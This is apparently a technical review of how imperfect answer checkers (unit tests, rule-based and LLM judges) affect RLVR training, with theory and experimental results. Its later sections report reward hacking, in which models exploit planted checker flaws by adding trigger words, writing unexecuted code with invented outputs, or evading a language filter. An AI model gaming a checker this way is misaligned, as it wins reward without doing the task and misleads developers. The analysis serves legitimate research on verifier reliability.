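Rule-based answer checkers reject correct work mainly because the same answer can be written in many ways. Unit tests largely avoid this problem, since two very different programs can both pass. But a test suite covers only a limited number of inputs, and a wrong program passes if it is right on all of them.

### What a test suite misses

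MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners, has three tests per problem, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026). Suppose a problem of this kind asks for the largest number in a list, and a model writes this function:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

A function meant to find the largest number in a list returns 7 for [3, 7, 5], 10 for [10] and 9 for [2, 9, 9, 1], so it passes three reasonable tests. But it returns 0 instead of −2 for [−4, −2], because it starts from 0 and neither number is larger. The verifier's error is systematic, since the tests accept every rollout with this bug.

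If a program is wrong on a share $q$ of possible inputs, it passes $k$ randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-q)^k$. A program that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs passes three such tests 73 percent of the time, and one that is wrong on 0.1 percent still passes 764 tests 47 percent of the time. Good test writers therefore choose inputs deliberately, including empty lists, negative numbers and other cases that programmers tend to forget.

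Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much HumanEval's tests missed. Their system, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, then automatically altered them to produce many more, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It ran the benchmark's reference solution on each input to get the expected output. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 (by their count) to 764.1.

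ChatGPT wrote one program that was meant to return the elements shared by two lists, in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The longer suite exposed the mistake, which the original tests had missed.

The extra tests lowered pass@k across 26 models, with a maximum drop of 19.3 to 28.9 percent depending on $k$. They also changed the ranking, as two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the longer suite. The original tests had therefore inflated some models' scores more than others. A reduced suite averaging 16.1 tests per problem was about as effective as the full one, so the choice of inputs mattered more than the number of tests.

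A test suite's false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs it accepts, which differs from the fall in pass@k under a longer suite. Suppose the original tests accept 80 of 100 programs and the longer suite accepts 68 of them. The score falls by 15 percent, but the original tests accepted 12 of the 32 wrong programs, a false-positive rate of 37.5 percent. This calculation assumes that the longer suite judges programs correctly, which also needs checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP by Zhang and colleagues in which only about half of the programs caught by extended tests proved wrong on inspection.

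Some false positives come from the software that runs the tests. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately built a faulty checker that ran only the visible tests and accepted printed text in place of a returned value. It accepted all 16 wrong programs in one trial, while a stricter checker with hidden tests accepted none. In a separate trial with 100 wrong programs, the faulty checker accepted 55. Requiring a returned value reduced that to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Ray designed both the bugs and the fixes, so these figures show how much each fix can matter but not how common such bugs are.

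### Tests on real codebases

SWE-bench asks a model to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. The checker runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that many of the original tests were too specific and some had nothing to do with the reported problem, so they could reject correct solutions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, partly to solve this problem.

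SWE-bench Verified was only partly successful. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026) reports that 35.5 percent of the audited tasks relied on function names that the prompt did not mention, and 18.8 percent tested for unrelated features. If the tests call a function by the name the original developer gave it, an equally good fix that uses another name will fail.

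The 59.4 percent is about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16 percent of the full set. The share is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because the audit chose tasks that models often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are one cause of such failures. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those tasks.

Gupta and Joshi report a study that looked for lenient tests by having an automated attacker repeatedly try to find a wrong patch that passed. It succeeded on 28.5 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, and on 18.4 percent when allowed only one attempt. Both figures count tasks rather than wrong responses, and the attacker was trying to get wrong patches accepted, so neither is a false-positive rate. But they show that the benchmark's tests, which reject some correct patches, also accept some wrong ones. A test suite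 can require a function name that the task never mentions and still omit an input that would expose a bug.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, according to Whale Alert. Models that scored about 70 percent on Verified scored about 23 percent on the public part of Pro. The lower scores don't show that Pro has better tests, because harder tasks would lower scores, and so would tests that reject more correct solutions.

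Both benchmarks are for evaluating models, so errors in their tests distort published scores but don't directly affect training. But training tasks can have the same weakness. In the study that Gupta and Joshi report, the attacker also got wrong patches accepted on at least 25.0 percent of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection built for training software agents.

### Why tests written by models reject correct programs

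Writing good tests by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask language models to do it. Each test needs an input and an expected output, and the model has to work out the expected output itself. If it gets the output wrong, every correct program fails the test.

A program must pass every test to earn the reward, so a single wrong test can make a suite reject every correct program. If each test independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a suite of ten has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one wrong test ($1-0.95^{10}$). Adding tests therefore catches more wrong programs but also makes it more likely that the suite will reject all the correct ones.

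Tests written by a model may also check behaviour the problem doesn't specify. For example, if a problem asks for the largest number in a list but doesn't say what to do when the list is empty, one correct program might return nothing and another might raise an error. A test that requires one of these results will reject a correct program that produces the other.

Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9 percent of the tests a model wrote to repair faulty suites were defective and rejected the reference patch. The new tests replaced false positives with false negatives. Developers can catch this defect by running the tests on the reference solution and discarding any that it fails.

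EvalPlus avoids most of these errors by using a model only to suggest inputs and taking the expected outputs from the reference solution. Liu and colleagues also wrote conditions for valid inputs, such as requiring a number to be positive, and discarded any input that broke them. But if the reference solution makes an arbitrary choice, such as how to order equally good results, the tests will still require that choice.

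### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise that "odd" and "any odd number of participants" are the same answer, which a rule-based checker cannot. But a model that accepts different phrasings of the correct answer may also accept answers that mean something else.

The 168 false positives and 81 false negatives that Cai and colleagues counted among a model judge's verdicts on 500 responses limit how good that judge can have been. If $c$ responses were correct, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to

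$$\frac{168}{500-c} + \frac{81}{c}$$

This sum is smallest when $c$ is about 205, where it is 0.96, so Youden's J, which is one minus the sum, was at most 0.04. A judge that accepted responses at random would have a J of 0, so this judge's verdicts carried almost no information about correctness.

Few judges are this bad. The paper's appendix lists the model verifier's inputs as the problem and the response, without the reference answer, which may explain the result. Without a reference answer, a judge has to solve the problem itself or decide whether the solution looks convincing.

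In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges that did have the reference answer. They collected 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them. Human annotators found 45 percent of the responses correct. The judges included general-purpose language models and models trained specifically to verify answers. Each saw either the whole response or only the boxed answer, and could write up to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. Several models that reason before giving a verdict produced no valid verdict within 8 tokens.

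The paper reports accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, and recall, the share of correct responses that a judge accepted. Together with the 45 percent figure, these imply a false-positive rate. Qwen3-14B, for example, had an accuracy of 91.1 percent and a recall of 93.7 percent, so

$$0.911 = 0.45 \times 0.937 + 0.55 \times (1-\rho^+)$$

which gives a $\rho^+$ of about 11 percent. The table compares four judges that saw the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens:

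| Judge | Type | Accuracy | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | trained verifier | 90.1% | 14.5% | about 6% |
| general-verify | trained verifier | 79.0% | 7.0% | about 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | general model | 91.1% | 6.3% | about 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | general model | 81.9% | 6.5% | about 28% |

The last column could be off by a few points because the overall scores seem to be based on fewer biology questions than the paper describes.

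A developer can't predict a judge's errors from its type and has to measure them. Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are strict and accurate, while general models accept more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The xVerify models fit this description, but general-verify, a trained verifier, is the most lenient of the four. The most accurate judge in this setting is Qwen3-14B, a general model.

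Some of the paper's other results are hard to trust. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 92.0 percent of correct mathematics responses with the 8-token limit but only 47.5 percent with the longer one. Its accuracy barely changed, and the paper describes it as giving a verdict without reasoning, so the limit should have made little difference. An error in the tables is more likely than a real change of this size.

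Model judges can also be stricter than rules. xVerify-8B-I rejected 44 percent of correct mathematics responses, while rule-based checkers typically reject 5 to 20 percent, though the questions xVerify was tested on were harder than those in most training sets. Gupta and Joshi similarly found that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2 percent of correct responses and accepted 2.0 percent of wrong ones. They made the wrong responses by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

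### Harder questions and shared mistakes

Judges make more errors on difficult questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark on which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. The effect can be much larger when the judge has no reference answer. Zhou and colleagues found that one such judge rejected 0.6 percent of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent of those to the hardest quarter.

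This is a particular problem for RLVR because rare correct responses to hard questions earn the largest advantages and are also the ones the judge is most likely to reject.

Some judges even approve responses that have no content.

Li and colleagues recommend using a general model as a first filter and a trained verifier as a second. If a response had to satisfy both Qwen3-14B and xVerify-8B-I, and the two made independent errors, the pair would accept less than 1 percent of wrong responses. It would also reject about 20 percent of correct ones, more than either judge alone. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models acting as judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones, so adding more judges removes far fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

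## Random errors and the learning signal they leave

Suppose a checker with random errors rewards 10 percent of wrong responses and rejects 20 percent of correct ones. A correct response then receives an average reward of 0.8, and a wrong one receives 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is Youden's J. Training should still favour correct responses, though less strongly than with a perfect checker.

### What remains after subtracting the average

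One equation gives both averages. With $r^*$ for the true reward and $\tilde{r}$ for the checker's reward,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The checker accepts a wrong response ($r^*=0$) with probability $\rho^+$, the false-positive rate, and a correct one ($r^*=1$) with probability $1-\rho^-$. J is the second probability minus the first. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

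GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $s$ of the responses is correct, the average in a large group is close to $\rho^+ + Js$, and subtracting it gives

$$(\rho^+ + J r^*) - (\rho^+ + J s) = J\,(r^* - s)$$

The false-positive rate cancels because it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every response. A perfect checker would give $r^*-s$, so random errors multiply the signal by J. In the earlier example of two correct responses in eight, a J of 0.7 shrinks the undivided advantages from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.525 and −0.175 on average.

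As Gupta and Joshi point out, this scaling is exact for algorithms such as Dr. GRPO, which only subtract the mean. It also holds only on average. In any one group, a false positive still makes a wrong response more probable, and such mistakes cancel out only over many groups.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which random errors change too. If the checker rewards a share $q = \rho^+ + Js$ of all responses, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

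$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This gap depends on both J and which errors the checker makes. If the policy answers a hard question correctly 2 percent of the time, a perfect checker rewards 2 percent of responses, and the gap is $1/\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 7.1$. The checker with 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives (J = 0.7) rewards $0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 11.4$ percent of responses, which reduces the gap to $0.7/\sqrt{0.114 \times 0.886} \approx 2.2$. The table compares these two checkers with two others whose J is also 0.7.

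| Checker | Responses rewarded | Share of rewarded responses that are wrong | Advantage gap | Gap relative to a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0% | 0% | 7.1 | 100% |
| 30% false negatives | 1.4% | 0% | 6.0 | 83% |
| 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 11.4% | 86% | 2.2 | 31% |
| 30% false positives | 31.4% | 94% | 1.5 | 21% |

On a hard question, false negatives make rewards even rarer. This lowers the standard deviation of the rewards, and dividing the signal by a smaller standard deviation restores part of what was lost. False positives make rewards more common and raise the standard deviation, which weakens the signal further. Most of the rewards then go to wrong responses because there are so many of them.

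On questions the model usually solves, false negatives shrink the gap more than false positives do, the reverse of what happens on questions it usually fails. If the policy is right 98 percent of the time, a 30 percent false negative rate reduces the gap to 21 percent of its clean size, while a 30 percent false positive rate reduces it only to 83 percent. At a success rate of 50 percent, either kind of error reduces it to 73 percent.

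These figures assume a very large group. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65, so a perfect checker can't produce a gap of 7.1. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the checker with both kinds of error leaves 62 percent of the clean gap on the hard question, and the one with only false negatives leaves 71 percent. Small groups also often lack a correct response. When the policy succeeds 2 percent of the time, 85 percent of groups of eight have none. A perfect checker gives no gradient for those groups, whereas a 10 percent false-positive rate puts at least one reward into 57 percent of them. The resulting updates favour one wrong response over another at random.

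### Why a positive J should be enough

Rad and colleagues use the advantage gap to predict a whole training run. They treat each question as a choice among a few approaches, some of which lead to the right answer. They then replace the random samples with their averages, a simplification that physicists call a mean-field approximation. In the simplest case, with one right approach and one wrong one, the probability $p$ of choosing the wrong one changes over time as

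$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes chooses each approach, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, $p$ falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is 0, the equation predicts no change, and only chance moves the model. If J is negative, $p$ rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew. Adding more right and wrong approaches changes the speed but not the direction.

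Rad and colleagues describe the effect of errors when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay learning but do not change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. This is only a rough guide, because the standard deviation also changes. On the hard question above, a J of 0.7 would suggest training 1.4 times as long, but a gap of 31 percent makes learning more than three times as slow at first.

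Their own equations also show that noise does more than slow training by a constant factor. Late in training, when the model is nearly always right, its remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the checker produces no false negatives, but only to $1/t$ if it produces any. With false negatives, reducing the error a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many steps instead of ten times as many. The model still approaches perfect accuracy, but the delay caused by false negatives grows without limit as it gets closer.

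The prediction depends on small updates and on training without a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference policy, so training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. A lower J weakens the push and leaves the model closer to where it started. Random errors can therefore permanently lower accuracy under a KL penalty.

### Errors injected into programming rewards

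To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, sampling eight responses per problem and using no KL penalty. They checked each program with a test suite, then flipped the verdict at random, independently for each response. Every run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the 594 validation problems.

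| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The runs don't show that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged, because they ended while the noisy models were still well behind. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes through the data are too few to show where accuracy would level off.

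The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about late training, but that result implies the opposite, because the error shrinks faster when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation gives a better explanation. These models solved few problems, and false positives do more harm on hard questions. If every problem had a 12.8 percent success rate, groups of eight would keep 33 percent of the clean advantage gap with only false negatives and 27 percent with only false positives. The actual runs kept 40 and 23 percent of the clean improvement, respectively. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the percentages need not match, but the order does. A model that already solved most of its training problems might show the opposite order.

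The collapse at a J of −0.1 is much larger than the theory implies. That run's initial advantage gap was less than a third the size of the gap in the run with 70 percent false positives, yet its accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while accuracy in the other run rose by only 1.8. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, which the software cuts off and gives a reward of 0. This would add false negatives and push J down further.

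### Errors that flip a whole group

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested flipped rewards on mathematics. They trained models on 57,000 problems, using PPO without a KL penalty and sampling four responses to each problem. For each problem selected for corruption, they reversed the rewards of all four responses.

If rewards are reversed for a share $f$ of questions, both error rates equal $f$, so J is $1-2f$. With rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, J is 0.2, but Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from about 5 percent on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with correct rewards. At 50 percent, where J is 0, training failed. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B also learned with 40 percent reversed, though more slowly. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0 percent on MATH-500 with only 30 percent reversed, where J is 0.4.

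Lv and colleagues infer that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. This may be true, but it isn't needed to explain why Qwen improved, because a J of 0.2 still favours correct responses on average. It is harder to explain why the 7B model levelled off within 150 steps, as it did with correct rewards, when a J of 0.2 should make learning about five times slower. Perhaps much of its improvement required little information about correctness. Some Qwen models improve with rewards whose J is 0. But training failed here with 50 percent flips, where J is also 0, which is evidence against this explanation.

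The theory rules out a collapse at any positive J, so it cannot explain the Llama result. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. Chance may also have contributed. Rad and colleagues note that real updates fluctuate around the average because each uses a limited number of responses, and that these fluctuations shrink in proportion to the square root of the group size. A series of bad updates could leave a weak model with almost no correct responses to reinforce, even if the average update pointed the right way. Lv and colleagues did not test this.

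They chose to flip whole questions because they believed that flipping responses separately would only slow learning and hardly affect the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two methods and found that flipping responses separately did more damage. They trained models with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, sampling 16 responses to each and using no KL penalty. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. They flipped 10 percent of the test results in four ways and scored the models on 90 other problems, using correct test results. The table gives the best average score in each setting, as a percentage.

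| What each flip changed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All tests for all 16 responses | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test for all 16 responses | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests for one response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test for one response | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flips that affected the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and flips that affected individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but flips to individual responses did more harm in both models.

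The average reward cannot explain this difference, because all four methods change it in the same way. Plesner and colleagues trace it to GRPO's normalisation. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A_i + f(-A_i) = (1-2f)A_i$$

so the average still points in the right direction whenever $f$ is below one half. Flipping responses separately has no such simple effect, because it changes how the responses rank within the group.

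This can matter a lot when every response in a group is correct. Reversing all 16 rewards turns sixteen 1s into sixteen 0s, so the advantages stay at zero and the model doesn't change. If each reward is instead flipped separately with a probability of 10 percent, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one of the 16 correct responses loses its reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is −3.75, and training makes that correct program less probable. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct responses, so more of the updates come from the checker's mistakes. Real checkers' errors partly cluster within groups, so their effect probably lies between those of the two methods.

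Plesner and colleagues also flipped whole groups at increasing rates. Averaged over two fixed points late in training, Qwen3 8B scored within 1 point of its clean score of 89.0 at every rate up to 20 percent, and lost 1.4 points at 25 percent and 2.0 at 30 percent. These estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval at 20 percent that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval also leaves out the uncertainty from having only 90 validation problems. Measured by each run's best score instead, the loss was 8.3 points at 40 percent and 30.1 at 50 percent.

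The model improved even at 50 percent flips, from 48.7 before training to a best average of 59.9. The theory predicts no improvement at this rate, where J is 0, but part of the reward was still accurate. The experimenters never flipped the −0.25 penalty for a response without a properly marked block of code, so the model could learn to format its programs even though the test results carried no information.

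A smaller trial used GPQA, which contains graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 54.0 to 60.0 percent with correct rewards and to 60.3 percent with rewards flipped in 30 percent of groups. Each setting had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues used a different training algorithm, so this is weak evidence that the tolerance extends beyond code.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates to find out which error did more harm, but the experiment could not show this because of its design. For each group of responses, the software decided separately whether to turn every pass into a fail and whether to turn every fail into a pass. Making only one of these changes gives all the responses the same reward, so every advantage is zero whichever change was made. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution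 of advantages unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as advising developers to prioritise precision, but Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish that precision should take priority.

### Why the reported losses differ

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) proposed correcting the gradient for known error rates and compared this with ordinary training on noisy rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, independent random flips lowered the uncorrected models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. The training conditions explain at least part of the 30.7-point loss, which seems to contradict the idea that random errors only delay learning.

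These models trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning showed up as a smaller improvement. Training length also helps explain why the other experiments got different results. In the runs by Rad and colleagues, the model saw each problem twice, and with a J of 0.7 it kept 73 percent of the improvement that correct rewards produced. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B for 260 steps, which covered their much smaller set of problems about 33 times. With separate flips and a J of 0.8, the model kept 91 percent of the improvement. The tasks and models also differed, but a model that has time to level off should lose less to slow learning.

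Unlike the other three teams, El Mansouri and colleagues also used a KL penalty. The theory predicts a lower stopping point with this penalty, so Gupta and Joshi warn that longer training alone might not close the gap.

The same runs lacked GRPO's usual clipping, and restoring it in a short trial raised the score of a noisy run by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues assume updates too small to reach the clipping limit, so clipping plays almost no role in their analysis. In practice, an update based on mistaken rewards can be large, and clipping limits the damage it does. Their theory therefore can't be used to predict how much noise a run without clipping will tolerate.

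Differences between models remain the hardest to explain. In theory, any model that sometimes finds the right answer should improve when J is positive. But at the same 30 percent flip rate, Qwen3 8B lost about 2 points on MBPP, while Llama-3.1-8B stopped solving MATH-500 problems altogether. The teams used different tasks and algorithms, but Lv and colleagues found a similar contrast between Qwen and Llama when they used the same procedure for both. J describes the checker, so a developer cannot tell from J alone whether a particular model will learn.

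All of these experiments used artificial flips, which are milder than some real mistakes, such as wrong reference answers that match the model's own errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on natural false positives from incomplete unit tests. The tests separated right programs from wrong ones on average, so J was positive and the theory predicted that wrong programs would not become more common. This held in all three model families. The theory also predicts that wrong programs gradually disappear, but the share of false positives fell in only one family. It stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued for twice as long.

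## Errors that depend on how the response is written

Errors that depend on what the policy writes have less predictable effects than random flips, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues trained models against checkers with such errors, some errors only delayed learning, while others destroyed almost all of the model's ability at the task.

### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

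The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The researchers chose the difficulty so that both of their main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with a correct checker. They trained with DAPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 problems per step. A full run of 500 steps covered 32,000 problems without repeats.

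Each run used a checker with one planted flaw. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new sums after training, in percent.

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common LaTeX equation marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
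| Rejects correct responses that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes by how the oracle reward changes. In an ideal run, the checker makes almost no errors. In a delayed run, the oracle reward lags behind the ideal run but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but settles well below the ideal run. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

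The distinction between a delay and a plateau is not always clear. The researchers class random errors as a delay, but when the checker randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind when the run ended at step 500. We don't know whether that gap would have closed with more training.

### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

Neither keyword checker ever rejects a correct answer, so Youden's J can't fall below zero for either. The theory of random errors therefore predicts no collapse. That prediction fails here because the models learned to write responses that trigger the error.

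When the trigger was "Certainly", the models learned to open with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as before. Accuracy improved as long as some responses lacked the word, because the checker rewarded those responses only when they were correct. Once every response opened with "Certainly!", all four rewards in every group were equal and learning stopped, with Qwen at 64.3 percent accuracy.

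Even that improvement may have required little new skill. Untrained Qwen scored 53.3 percent when the researchers lowered its sampling temperature, which makes the model choose the most probable tokens more often.

When the trigger was "python", the models learned to write code-like text and then make up its output. For the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, one response contained a short program and gave −33.054 as the result. The program was never run, but the checker still rewarded the response.

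Suppose three of four responses contain such code and the last works through the sum in ordinary steps. If the last response is correct, all four earn a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing from them. If it is wrong, its advantage is −1.73. Ordinary steps never earn more than the code and sometimes earn less, so training gradually removes them. Training removes responses without "Certainly" in the same way, but a model can add that word and still do the arithmetic.

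With the "python" trigger, Qwen's pass@1 fell from 20.6 to 0.6 percent during the run. Gupta and Joshi describe the drop as starting from 85.6 percent, which is the score Qwen reached with a correct checker.

Other runs used checkers that rewarded the trigger only some of the time. When the checker rewarded "python" 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50 percent, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was close to ideal. One likely reason is that working through the problem soon earns more reward than using the trigger. At that rate, a wrong response with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, while careful arithmetic earns about 0.9 once the model has learned it.

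### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response $y_i$. Within one group, this is the same as

$$C(t) = \frac{p_t - s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

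where $p_t$ is the share of the trigger's responses that are correct and $s$ is the share of all responses that are correct. The conditional advantage is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than average, and negative if they are correct less often.

In the earlier group of eight responses, the two correct ones each had an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones each had −0.58. If a phrase appears in both correct responses and two of the wrong ones, its conditional advantage is $(2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58)/4 \approx 0.58$. If it appears only in wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

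To test the idea, the researchers collected 10,240 responses from untrained OLMo and listed phrases of three tokens that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They then trained about 60 models, each against a checker that rewarded a different phrase. These runs lasted up to 300 steps. The paper gives four examples, which show the main patterns:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
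|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, whether they were common or rare. For example, the model learned to say "add X to the result" at each addition, which did not harm the arithmetic, but the checker then rewarded every response. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. For example, "reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually faded and left training almost unharmed.

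The phrases may fade because the model learns the arithmetic before it learns to use them. Most responses then get the reward anyway, so adding a phrase gains almost nothing. A phrase that is already common when training begins is more likely to be learned before the arithmetic. "Reason step by" may also have been easier to learn because the model could copy it from the prompt. Egashira and colleagues instead explain the fading by saying that the oracle reward does not reinforce such phrases, but the model trains on the faulty checker's reward, which it always gets when it uses the phrase.

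Gupta and Joshi report that the drop in pass@1 follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The four examples do not fit this pattern. The product is about −0.017 for "reason step by", −0.008 for "let me verify", and 0.011 and 0.033 for the other two. As the product increases, the final reward rises from 0.02 to 0.89 and then falls to 0.72 and 0.68. A developer needs to know both quantities, because the effect of the frequency depends on the sign of the conditional advantage.

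### Why accepting near misses stops learning

A checker with a 10 percent tolerance accepts any answer from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the correct answer is 79.637. Getting within that range is much easier than getting every decimal place right, so this checker was soon rewarding almost every response.

When a checker rewards nearly every response, few groups contain the unequal rewards the model needs to learn. About 59 percent of groups of four contain both rewarded and rejected responses when the checker rewards 20 percent of responses, but only about 8 percent do when it rewards 98 percent. Even from those groups, the model learns only to avoid answers outside the accepted range, because the checker gives a near miss the same reward as an exact answer.

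Accuracy didn't collapse in the main runs, because the steps that lead to a nearly correct answer also help the models reach an exact one. The researchers suggest that the one-sided tolerance did worse because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

Approximate rewards help a model less, and can harm it more, when it is already good at the task. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a tolerance of 0.01 percent produced a plateau and every larger tolerance tested led to a collapse. Even a plateau can be unstable. One near-miss run trained with Dr. GRPO held steady until about step 200 and then began to decline slightly.

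### When false negatives cost more than time

Systematic false negatives usually only slow training, because the policy can switch to a form that the checker accepts. Qwen's score fell by less than one point under either rule about the equation marker.

Both models learned to get responses accepted even when the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that kept the language-detection software from classifying its responses as English. Both then learned the arithmetic and recovered their accuracy, though after a longer delay than with the marker rules. Still, neither model would suit a developer who wanted readable English answers.

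The model can learn to avoid these errors only if it can find a form that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every correct answer in some subject, all the rewards there are zero and the model learns nothing about that subject. With ordinary answer checkers, the model may also be unable to tell which form will be accepted. For example, a model that has found an angle of 45° can't see whether the answer key gives it in degrees or as $\pi/4$.

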